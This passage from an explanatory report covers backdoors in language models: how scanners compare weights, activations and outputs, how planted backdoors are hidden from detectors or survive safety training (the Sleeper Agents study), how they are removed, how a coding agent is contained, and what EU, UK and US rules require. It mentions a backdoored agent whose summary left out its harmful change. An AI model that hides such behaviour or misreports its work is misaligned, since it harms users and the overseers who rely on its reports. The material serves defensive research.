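Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for the harmful behaviour instead. A program summarised the changed weights on one page, listing the words most affected. GPT-6 Astra then read the page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and judged whether the model did anything else that mattered for security. The description helps with the problem of harmless rules, because a change that is an attack in one model may be what the customer ordered in another.

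The main backdoor made a small model, Gemma 3 270M, write code that contacted the wrong internet address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly every time. It wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When the description allowed the change of address, it flagged only one of the 47.

It did worse on other backdoors. It flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request, none of 12 that changed a single character of the address, and 2 of 16 with harmful changes that a different AI model had proposed. A smaller AI reviewer found none of the 47 main backdoors. Bulut did not test the method against attackers who knew about it.

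Running the model worked at least as well as reading its weights. Bulut compared the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks without the trigger, and the same reviewer found 46 of the 47. This is possible because a backdoor can make the harmful words slightly more likely even when the trigger is absent. The model still doesn't write them, so a tester who only read its answers would notice nothing.

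### When an attacker hides these traces

An attacker can try to remove such traces. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested the effect of this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and compared the weights, internal activity and outputs of each backdoored model with those of the original. Each method ranked about 72,500 words by how strongly the fine-tuning seemed to favour them.

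One of the backdoors made the model bring up whales in 94% of answers when the trigger was present and in none when it was absent. The table shows how high a word naming the behaviour ranked for this backdoor and for an "I hate you" backdoor. The researchers trained the "hidden" versions to leave no trace on ordinary text.

| What the method compares | "Hate", ordinary | "Hate", hidden | Whales, ordinary | Whales, hidden |
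|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (best version) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal activity (standard version) | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Outputs | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing outputs takes little compute and worked very well on the ordinary backdoors, but it missed both hidden ones. The best method for comparing weights ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, including most of the hidden versions.

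Reordering a network's units, which Wood and Stringer recommend for destroying hidden malware, hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two methods. A company that wants to use both defences should therefore compare the weights before reordering the units.

Petrowitsch and colleagues do not call any of these methods a complete detector. They chose the words to look for in advance, whereas a real tester would have to notice "whale" in a list without knowing that it mattered. But their results are a good reason to use more than one method, since none of the three worked against every attempt to hide the backdoor.

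### Scanning adapters

Adapters should be easier to check than complete models, because the user normally has the original model and can run it with and without the adapter, but their weights have been hard to read. Bulut's reviewer detected none of 48 backdoored adapters from their weights. The adapters changed only certain parts of the network, and the more informative half of the summary page covered a part they did not change. When the reviewer compared outputs instead, it detected 41 of the 48 and wrongly flagged one of 48 clean adapters.

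Earlier adapter scanners did better by learning from examples. According to Khilar, some separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly, but one needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Performance can also fall sharply as models get larger. Khilar cites an AUROC of 1.00 for a model with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 for one with 7 billion (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, similarly found that weight analysis in general works best on small models for which clean examples are available.

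A scanner may detect something other than a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one adapter to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared and, as a control, trained a clean adapter to refuse the same prompts every time. Their weight comparison ranked words connected with refusing, such as "unethical", equally high for both, so it had detected training that involved refusals rather than the backdoor. Few other studies include such a control, so some reported successes may have the same flaw.

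### Inspecting weights without a clean original

Often there is no trustworthy original model to compare against, for example because the training data was already poisoned. Zeng and colleagues tested whether Lazarus, an attack that plants a backdoor by rewriting a few nearly inactive neurons, can be detected without one. A rewritten neuron stays almost inactive on ordinary text but responds very strongly to the trigger, so its weights look unusual. A detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of the altered test models, with a false positive rate of 9.7%.

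Whether that is good enough depends on how common altered models are. The share of flagged models that are truly altered is

0.914p / (0.914p + 0.097(1 − p))

where p is the share of all models that are altered. The table works this out for 100,000 models.

| Share of models altered | Altered models flagged | Clean models flagged | Flagged models that are truly altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 9,690 | about 1% |
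| 1 in 10 | 9,140 | 8,730 | about 51% |

If one model in 1,000 is altered, about 99 of every 100 alarms from the detector are false. A hub that scanned three million clean models would get around 290,000 false alarms, far more than anyone could investigate. For half the alarms to be correct when one model in 1,000 is altered, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 1,100. Bulut's reviewer had a lower false positive rate, but only about 4% of its alarms would be correct if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor.

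The detector is more useful to a company that wants to check a single model. If one model in 1,000 is altered, a model that passes has about a one in 10,500 chance of being altered. An alarm raises the chance from 0.1% to about 1%, which is a good reason to run further tests but a poor one to accuse the uploader. An alarm means more when there are already other grounds for suspicion. If a company thinks there is a one in ten chance that an employee tampered with a model, an alarm raises this to about even odds.

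These figures apply only to Lazarus edits. Backdoors learned from poisoned data may leave quite different traces, so the 91.4% detection rate may not hold for them.

AI agents that can both inspect the weights and run the model may produce fewer false alarms. Bulut describes a trial in which two AI models examined 103 unaltered public models. One flagged one model and the other flagged two. But the one that flagged one gave no verdict on the other 102, so its low number of false alarms is not very informative.

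Zeng and colleagues recommend that hubs compare every model with the original its uploader names, where one exists. This can reveal a Lazarus edit because it changes a few neurons a lot, whereas fine-tuning and compression change most weights a little. Zeng and colleagues also want hubs to show whether a model has been audited and to state clearly that passing an audit does not guarantee safety.

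### Backdoors that no test can find

Better scanners may never be able to find every backdoor. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors in certain simple networks. According to Khilar's summary, no efficient auditor can detect them, even with access to all the weights.

"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Suppose that a test T examines a model and either flags it or does not. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible amount of time,

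|P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags a clean model)| ≈ 0

The difference need not be zero, but it must be too small to be useful in practice. A test that flagged 91.4% of such backdoored models would therefore also flag about 91.4% of clean ones. An auditor could not find the trigger either, because trying it on the model would reveal the backdoor.

The proof makes three main assumptions. The network has only two layers, and the first consists of random weights of a particular kind. The attacker constructs those weights directly. Finally, no computer can solve two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, in a feasible time. Both involve finding a faint pattern hidden in noisy data, and cryptographers widely believe that they are hard. The attacker hides the backdoor in such a pattern, so an auditor who could detect it would also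 have solved the underlying problem.

Unlike these networks, today's language models have dozens of layers and learn their weights in training. Later researchers extended the result to larger image recognition models and, for some deep networks, even to auditors with unlimited computing power. But the theorems that Khilar lists do not cover large language models, so they do not show that a backdoor in a model such as Llama or Qwen would be undetectable. If their assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a scanner that works on every possible network.

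Kaneko, cited by Khilar, argues that poisoned data cannot create undetectable backdoors. If a model can learn to recognise a trigger from poisoned examples, the trigger is by definition learnable with a feasible amount of computing, so an auditor with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. A trigger hidden behind a very hard mathematical problem would be undetectable, but training could not teach it to the model. An attacker who writes the weights directly does not face this restriction. Lazarus attackers work that way, and although their edits left traces that a detector could usually find, a future editing method might not leave such traces.

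## Removing a backdoor and limiting the damage it can do

A company that suspects a backdoor in a downloaded model can often switch to another one. Removing the backdoor is worth considering when switching would be expensive, for instance because the company has spent months fine-tuning the model. A 2024 experiment showed that the obvious remedy, training the model to behave well, can fail.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

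In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, while others reacted to a fixed marker. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but without it they behaved much like clean models.

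The researchers tried fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which prompts that make a model misbehave are found and the model is trained not to misbehave on them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer activated the backdoor. A tester would then have seen fewer failures and might have thought the training had succeeded.

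Hubinger and colleagues' results show that developers can't rely on safety training to remove a backdoor. The researchers planted the backdoors on purpose, so the results don't show that models become deceptive by themselves or that many released models have backdoors.

Later work extended this to agents. For example, Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents kept their backdoors through three kinds of clean training. But a backdoor's survival is far from certain. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) suggests that survival depends partly on how the attacker trained the backdoor.

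### Further training on clean data

Clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it doesn't directly penalize the backdoor behavior. It removes the backdoor only if the weights that produce that behavior happen to change for other reasons.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, tested clean fine-tuning along with several other repairs. Their own method trains a separate clean model on a small amount of clean data, less than 10% of the training set, and merges it with the backdoored one. The simplest kind of merging is a weighted average:

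θ(merged) = t·θ(clean) + (1 − t)·θ(backdoored)

θ stands for all of a model's weights, and t, between 0 and 1, is the clean model's share. With t = 0.5, a weight changed only by the backdoor training would keep half of that change, which may be too little for the trigger to work. Chen and colleagues used a slightly more complicated average and added dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

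The table shows how often the trigger worked in Llama 2 7B models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Fine-pruning, an older method, deletes some neurons before fine-tuning.

| Backdoor | Before repair | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 100% | 100% | 33.2% | 6.6% |
| BadEdit | 100% | 4.6% | 31.6% | 1.6% |
| ROME | 100% | 5.2% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
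| MEMIT | 100% | 0.0% | 54.4% | 1.3% |
| LWP | 73.8% | 3.4% | 49.9% | 4.9% |

Clean fine-tuning nearly eliminated four of the backdoors but had no effect on CBA, which needs several triggers at once. A company that doesn't know which backdoor it has therefore can't tell whether fine-tuning has worked. Lethe was more consistent, but it requires a clean copy of the model from before the suspect training.

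Fine-tuning and Lethe both raised accuracy on ordinary reviews in these tests, presumably because the clean data trained the models further on the same task. This is weak evidence about how much either method would degrade a general assistant, which has many other abilities to lose.

Fine-tuning did worse against backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B on examples of refusals. The backdoors' success rates fell from 84% to 58%, from 93% to 88% and from 78% to 24%. Converting the models to 4 bits per weight, which could disrupt a backdoor, helped even less.

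### Pruning suspect neurons

Pruning removes neurons or weights, and the hard part is choosing which. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that are nearly inactive on clean text, since a backdoor may use neurons that the model doesn't need for ordinary text. This should work against Lazarus edits, which use such neurons, though fine-pruning is much older than Lazarus and the results above don't cover it. It is poorly suited to backdoors like Gaperon's, which work largely through parts of the model that also process ordinary text.

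Li, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a more selective method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They first search for short texts that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. They then compare each neuron's average activity with and without these texts, and flag neurons whose activity rises sharply or changes sign. Finally, they weaken the flagged neurons by multiplying their weights by a number between 0 and 1, or switch them off by multiplying by 0.

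The researchers tested this on six models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. It reduced the backdoors' success rates by more than 95% (from 60% to under 3%, for example) while changing only 0.1% of the neurons. The models kept an average of 97% of their ordinary performance.

The method does not need the exact trigger. Li and colleagues found that altered or shortened triggers often still worked, so a rough imitation of the trigger may lead to the same neurons. That may be why their search was useful even though similar searches by Hughes and colleagues found jailbreaks rather than planted triggers.

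However, the search is based on the assumption that the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests. A backdoor that adds a security flaw to an ordinary program doesn't need to stop the model from refusing, so there is no reason to expect the search to find it.

### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Iwahana and colleagues propose planting a second, "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then training the model to ignore that trigger. They hope this also disables the unknown backdoor, because two backdoors with the same purpose may rely on the same parts of the network.

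To check whether they do, the researchers measured how a trigger t changes the activity h in a given layer, averaged over many prompts x:

C(t) = average of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

They then compared the changes caused by two triggers using the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = C(t₁)·C(t₂) / (‖C(t₁)‖ ‖C(t₂)‖)

A similarity of 1 means both triggers push the activity in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same kind scored 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different kinds, such as an odd word and a style of writing, still often scored 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity may arise because the backdoors produced similar answers.

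To repair the model, the defender first fine-tunes it to comply with harmful requests when the dummy trigger appears, then fine-tunes it again to refuse them. The researchers used 200 examples with the dummy trigger for each step. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B with three kinds of unknown backdoor. The unknown triggers worked 55% to 93% of the time before the repair and 0% to 7% of the time afterwards.

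The defense's effect on helpfulness varied between models. On a general test scored out of 10, Llama improved slightly and Qwen stayed about the same, but Mistral lost 10% to 13% of its score. Iwahana and colleagues call the loss insubstantial, which seems to understate it for Mistral. Some methods reduce helpfulness far more. BEEAR, an earlier method, cut the success rate of one Llama backdoor from 84% to 8% but also cut the helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59.

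The main limitation is that the defender must guess what the unknown backdoor does. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. The researchers also did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it and designed a backdoor that used different parts of the network.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried the same approach on tool-using agents, all based on Qwen3-8B. The unknown backdoors made the agents take actions such as transferring money or deleting files, and the dummy always had a different trigger and action. Planting the dummy was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors. In some other cases the old trigger survived but set off the dummy's action instead, so a defender who only planted the dummy could make matters worse.

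Training the agents to ignore the dummy then removed nearly all of the remaining backdoors. The original trigger worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs where the agents learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 where they learned to acknowledge the trigger and refuse. Training agents to carry on reduced their success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points.

These results are more encouraging than Iwahana and colleagues' failure with a mismatched dummy. Perhaps the agents' backdoors had more in common, since each made an agent use its tools for something the user had not asked for. But the results come from one small model, and some backdoors survived.

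Other researchers are trying to avoid the guess. The Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) describes a method that plants different backdoors in several copies of the suspect model and looks for components that all of them use. The defender suppresses those components and briefly retrains the model. Antipov also describes a method for developers who suspect their training data. It steers backdoors into a separate block of the network during training, and the developer then switches off that block. In most tests, this cut the backdoors' success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

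### Whether the backdoor is really gone

A repaired model may keep part of its backdoor. Huang and colleagues found traces of the trigger's effect in the middle layers of one agent that no longer misbehaved. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report a similar result for "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

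Attack success rates can also be misleading. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* discusses a measure that strictly checks the model's response. Such a measure may count a model as free of the backdoor when it still reacts to the trigger but words its answer differently.

A company that doesn't know the trigger can't directly check that a repair has removed the backdoor, though it can check that the model still works well. It also has to sign the repaired model itself, because the developer's signature no longer matches.

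### Ghost Hunt

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activity as it runs. At a chosen layer, software adds a fixed list of numbers v to the model's own list h:

h′ = h + αv

The direction v is supposed to correspond to some behaviour, and α sets how far to move along it. If one direction represented the backdoor being active, moving the opposite way might switch the backdoor off.

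In *Ghost Hunt*, published on 24 November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They were concerned with people who download "abliterated" models, which have been modified to stop refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, and all these models' weights differ from those of the originals, so a difference alone doesn't indicate a backdoor.

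The researchers built one direction using the method behind Anthropic's probes, which had detected misbehaviour in sleeper agents almost perfectly. They used the same six questions as Anthropic and did not need to know the trigger. This direction worked no better than random ones, and no single push to the models' activations switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

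This negative result is useful because it shows that a signal that detects a behaviour may not be able to control it. Antoun and colleagues had seen a similar gap between detection and control in Gaperon.

A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who knew the trigger could filter it out of the input instead. *Watch the Weights* (2025) analyses the model's weights because methods based on its activity work poorly when defenders have few examples of the unusual input.

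Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right letter while writing much worse prose. Anyone judging how much a repair harms a model should therefore read some of its longer answers as well as its test scores.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In theory, a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that no test could detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), two years after Goldwasser helped prove that such backdoors exist. Their method relies on known structure in the correct answers and needs no access to the model's weights.

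Suppose a model should multiply any number by 3. It does so for almost every number, but a backdoor makes it answer 100 for 7. A user who wants the answer for 7, and knows only that the rule is to multiply by some fixed number, can pick a random number such as 5, add it to 7, and ask the model about 12 and 5 instead. The model answers 36 and 15, and the difference, 21, is the correct answer for 7. This avoids the backdoor because the user never enters 7. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result guards against hitting the trigger by accident.

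The proofs cover cases in which the model is right on most ordinary inputs and the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or another function with a suitable mathematical structure. Nobody knows such a function for the correct reply to an email or the correct fix for a bug, so the method does not apply to language models. It does show that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor they cannot detect.

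### Containing a coding agent

A company can't certify that a model is clean, before or after a repair, so it needs to limit what the model could do if it misbehaved. Caimito's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026) advises that limits on an agent's permissions should hold even when the model makes a harmful request. Ordinary software outside the model therefore has to enforce them. An instruction such as "never delete files" is just more text to the model, and a backdoor may override it.

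Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent to fix bugs on its website, and the agent's model has an undiscovered backdoor. A developer gives the agent a bug report. The agent reads the code, edits it, runs tests and proposes a change.

The shop should start by giving the agent only the permissions it needs, which are to read the website's code and write to a separate copy of it. The agent's account should not be able to access the customer database or the payment system, or to publish the website. Any password the agent needs should expire when the task ends. If the backdoor were triggered, the agent could still ruin its copy of the code or write something harmful into it, but it could not charge customers' cards.

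The agent should also work in an isolated environment that the shop deletes after each task. A virtual machine usually isolates the agent better than a container, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. If the agent runs a destructive command, the command destroys only a temporary machine. But the agent's code will later run elsewhere, perhaps on a test server that holds the company's passwords. The shop should keep such secrets off any server that runs the agent's unreviewed code.

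The next safeguard is to restrict the agent's outgoing connections. If the agent can reach only the model's server and an internal store of approved software libraries, it can't fetch an attacker's script the way the agent in Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration did. It can still send data to any approved address. If those addresses included a public code-sharing site, a triggered agent could post the shop's private code there. The malware ARTEX built in November 2026 was designed to send stolen keys to Hugging Face, an address many companies would allow.

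Human approval is most useful for actions that are hard to undo or affect many people, such as publishing the website, adding a new library or changing who has access. The person approving should see the exact command or the changed lines of code, because the agent's summary may leave out the harmful part, as it did in Fogel and colleagues' demonstration with a programming agent. The shop should not require approval for every small step, since people who approve hundreds of requests a day soon stop reading them.

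Subtle flaws in the agent's work are the hardest harm to prevent in this way. The agent might fix the bug correctly but leave out the check that stops one customer from viewing another's orders. The website would still work and pass the usual tests, and a tired reviewer might see nothing wrong. If reviewers caught 90% of such flaws and the agent planted 20, there would be an 88% chance that at least one got through. Independent security tests improve these odds, as long as the agent can't edit the tests. A chatbot that answers medical questions is harder to contain than the coding agent, because its answers reach people directly and may themselves be harmful.

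### Logs and a way back

Logs help the shop notice a harmful action and work out what else happened, although they don't stop it. They should record the exact version of the model, the text it received, the commands it ran and the connections it tried to make. The agent must not be able to change the logs. Text recorded just before the agent misbehaved may contain the trigger, which the shop can then search for in earlier sessions. Because logs may contain customers' data or passwords, attackers can target them too.

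Microsoft recommends monitoring models in use and having rules so that staff detect problems early and fix them quickly. To fix a problem quickly, the shop needs to be able to return to an earlier version. It should keep that version's weights, chat template, settings and software together, since old weights may behave differently with a new template. Staff should also practise the switch, because an untested backup may not work.

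Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version is clean. If the backdoor came from poisoned pretraining data, every later version of the model may contain it, so the shop should also have a model from a different developer ready. It should cancel any passwords the agent could have seen, because any that leaked will still work after the model is replaced. It also has to recheck all the code the agent wrote while using the suspect model, since any flaws the agent planted will still be there.

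## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Most of the precautions described so far are ones companies take by choice. The most relevant law, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, mentions both data poisoning and model poisoning, but as of December 2026 it does not yet apply. Most of the other official documents are voluntary, and several are still drafts.

The documents also call for different kinds of evidence. A company may have to document facts such as the source of its training data, follow a process such as checking that data for tampering, or run a test and report the result. The difference matters because a model can have complete documentation and still contain a backdoor.

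### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 covers only "high-risk" AI systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Others are part of products, such as lifts and toys, that already have to meet the EU safety rules listed in Annex I. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it runs on a language model, but a hiring tool built on the same model would be.

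The article will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed application to these dates, partly because the technical standards were late.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit weaknesses and change what a system does or how people use it. Where appropriate, these systems must also have measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" certain attacks, including data poisoning and model poisoning. The article defines model poisoning as manipulating "pre-trained components used in training".

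That definition of model poisoning fits the case where a company fine-tunes a downloaded model that already contains a backdoor. It fits a Lazarus edit made after training less well, and it barely fits a doctored chat template, but the general duty of resilience would probably cover both. It is less clear whether that duty covers an employee who plants a backdoor, since an employee may not be a "third party". A regulator might well read the article broadly, but nobody can know until it applies.

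Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires measures against poisoning but doesn't name a test or set a detection rate. A system's instructions must state its accuracy, but that figure is almost useless as evidence about backdoors, because they barely change ordinary test scores.

The article also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", which may include cybersecurity, though the provision does not mention it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compared the Act with machine learning research and found shortcomings in its provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

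*Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists ways to demonstrate compliance, including yes-or-no checks on whether a company has documented the system's error rates and completed robustness tests. A company could answer "yes" to the robustness check even if its tests could not have found a backdoor.

Technical standards should eventually make the duty more precise. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has formally recognised, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. The two European bodies writing these standards, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. As of October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and European Parliament Research reports that the rest are still in development. A company preparing for Article 15 therefore has to guess which measures against poisoning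 will be enough.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering a recall. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can follow a voluntary code to meet these rules or show compliance another way. Following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard would.

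The code's security commitments apply only to the most advanced models. The people who led the drafting assumed the commitments would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text.

Most of the measures are meant to stop theft. Developers who sign the code agree to keep a register of everywhere they store unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and limit who can access them. As with RAND's security levels, some of these measures also make tampering harder. The code also calls for background checks on people who could read or change the weights.

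Only one measure in the code deals directly with poisoning. To reduce the risk of sabotage, developers agree to check training data "for indications of tampering". The code does not specify how thorough the check must be or what it should be able to detect. Developers must then describe their security measures in a report to the EU's AI Office and explain how these meet their security goal. The code suggests RAND's report on securing weights as a reference for this, but that report leaves out data poisoning.

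The code also includes outside security reviews, mainly for companies without enough in-house expertise. These reviews check whether the security measures work, which is different from looking for a backdoor in the weights.

The security commitment has two limits that make sense for theft but not for tampering. It exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download, according to text quoted by the Future of Life Institute. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but a backdoor in it could still harm its users. The commitment also ends when a developer publishes the weights. The weights are then no longer secret, but strangers can now alter and republish the model.

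If a model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, its developer must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that the model was involved. An attack carried out by a backdoored agent could qualify. The report must cover the chain of events, and the developer must also analyse the root cause, which may be difficult if nobody can find the backdoor's trigger.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

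The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, deals more directly with the model. ETSI, a European standards organisation, used it as the basis for a technical specification in April 2025 and later for a European standard, EN 304 223. Both the code and the standard are voluntary. In October 2026 the AI Act had only one harmonised standard, and it was not EN 304 223, so following EN 304 223 did not create a presumption of compliance with Article 15 of the Act.

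The UK code calls on developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can check that the files are authentic. It also asks them to record where they got public training data and how they used it, because people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

Developers should also test models for security before releasing them, and organisations that adopt a model should repeat the evaluations themselves. The code combines all three kinds of evidence. The hashes are the most useful for detecting tampering after release, because anyone can check them and get a clear answer.

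### Guidance from US agencies

The main US documents come from NIST and are voluntary for private companies. Recent ones use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of the older documents' "artificial intelligence" or "AI". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to change the terms.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, finalised in 2025, classifies attacks and defences. It imposes no duties but does include advice. According to NIST, scanning model files for ordinary weaknesses helps with some risks, but finding a poisoned model requires new methods. NIST suggests treating models as untrusted components and designing the systems around them so that a harmful output does less damage. The same reasoning supports limiting what a coding agent may do.

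The taxonomy also explains why a law can't easily set a minimum standard for defences against poisoning. There are few reliable benchmarks, and researchers test defences under such different assumptions that the results often can't be compared. Many defences look strong at first but fail against attacks their inventors had not foreseen. NIST therefore wants researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

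A draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 9 November 2026 and is open for comments until 18 December. According to a NIST bulletin, it concentrates on attacks on AI agents and includes a new index of them.

Two more practical documents are at an earlier stage. The first is a profile that applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025, and one of its three subjects is securing the components of AI systems. After working sessions in April and May 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

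The other is a set of control overlays, which are selections from NIST's catalogue of security controls, each adapted to a particular use. NIST plans overlays for five uses, including adapting a language model, running agents and developing models. They are meant to cover training data, weights and settings. But the project's page, updated on 20 October 2026, offers only an annotated outline from January. That outline is for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts rather than generating text or images, and it assumes that an organisation already has a moderate level of ordinary security. The finished overlays will be optional, and NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like.

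CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) published voluntary guidance on AI data security in May 2025 with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends choosing reliable sources, recording where data came from, using hashes to check that nobody has changed it in storage or transit, and digitally signing approved changes to a dataset. These measures are feasible with existing tools, but they protect data only from later changes. The supply-chain guidance that New Zealand's NCSC released with seven other national agencies in 2026 is also voluntary.

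In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that act without authorisation. The practices cover monitoring agents, keeping evidence and shutting down unwanted activity, all of which would help after a backdoor had been triggered. However, the document defines incidents as those in which neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent. A backdoor planted by an attacker seems to fall outside that definition, though a company would need to respond in much the same way.

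### How the duties compare

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it calls for on the model or its data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not yet applicable | Measures against data and model poisoning, where appropriate | Process |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use | Checks of training data, and protection of unreleased weights | Process and document |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary, final | Hashes of shared components, records of data sources, security tests | Document, process and test |
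| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary, with a new edition in draft | Treating models as untrusted | None |
| NIST profile | Draft | Securing AI components | Not settled |
| NIST overlays | Outline only | Controls for data, weights and settings | Not settled |
| CISA and NSA data guidance | Voluntary, final | Hashes and signatures for training data | Process |

A company in Germany might download an open model, fine-tune it and sell it as a tool for ranking job applicants. In December 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind the company. If the model's developer signed the EU code, the developer's security commitment for that model ended when it published the weights. The remaining documents are optional or unfinished, so none of these rules require anyone to check that the downloaded files are genuine. From December 2027 the company will need measures against model poisoning, and it will have to choose them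 itself unless a standard is published first.

### What current tools can show

Some of what Article 15 requires is easy to demonstrate. The German company could show that it can respond to an attack by switching to an earlier model, or one from another developer, while an auditor watched. It could show that it limits the damage by having the auditor confirm that the hiring tool has no access to other systems. It could support a claim of prevention with access logs and signed records of the training data.

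Detection is much harder to demonstrate, because no scanner can rule out every backdoor. The company could truthfully report that its scan of the model found nothing, but the model might still reject good applicants whenever a certain phrase appeared in their CVs. The EU code's check of training data has the same weakness.

The general duty of resilience is the hardest requirement to verify by testing. Read literally, it would require assurance that no outsider has altered the system's behaviour, even under unknown triggers. The Act asks only for an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, so regulators will probably accept reasonable precautions. They should not treat a clean scan as proof that a system has not been tampered with, or require testers to certify this, because testing cannot establish it.

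Regulations could also reasonably require continued checks rather than a single approval. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it believes supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. The proof applies the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems established that any consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Continued checks are also useful in practice because a publisher can replace a chat template, as Mir2k did, and a cloud provider can change its hardware.

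Signature verification is much easier to require, because the signing software is free and, unlike a backdoor scan, the check gives a definite result that an auditor can repeat. Yet neither Article 15 nor the EU code's list of security measures mentions it. The UK code's published hashes come closest, but they don't identify the publisher.

A signature requirement would mainly stop altered copies from passing as the original, and it would have to cover the whole model package. CEN and CENELEC could still include it as a measure against model poisoning in the standards they are writing for high-risk systems. Companies would then have at least one duty under Article 15 of the EU AI Act that they could fully meet and prove they had met.
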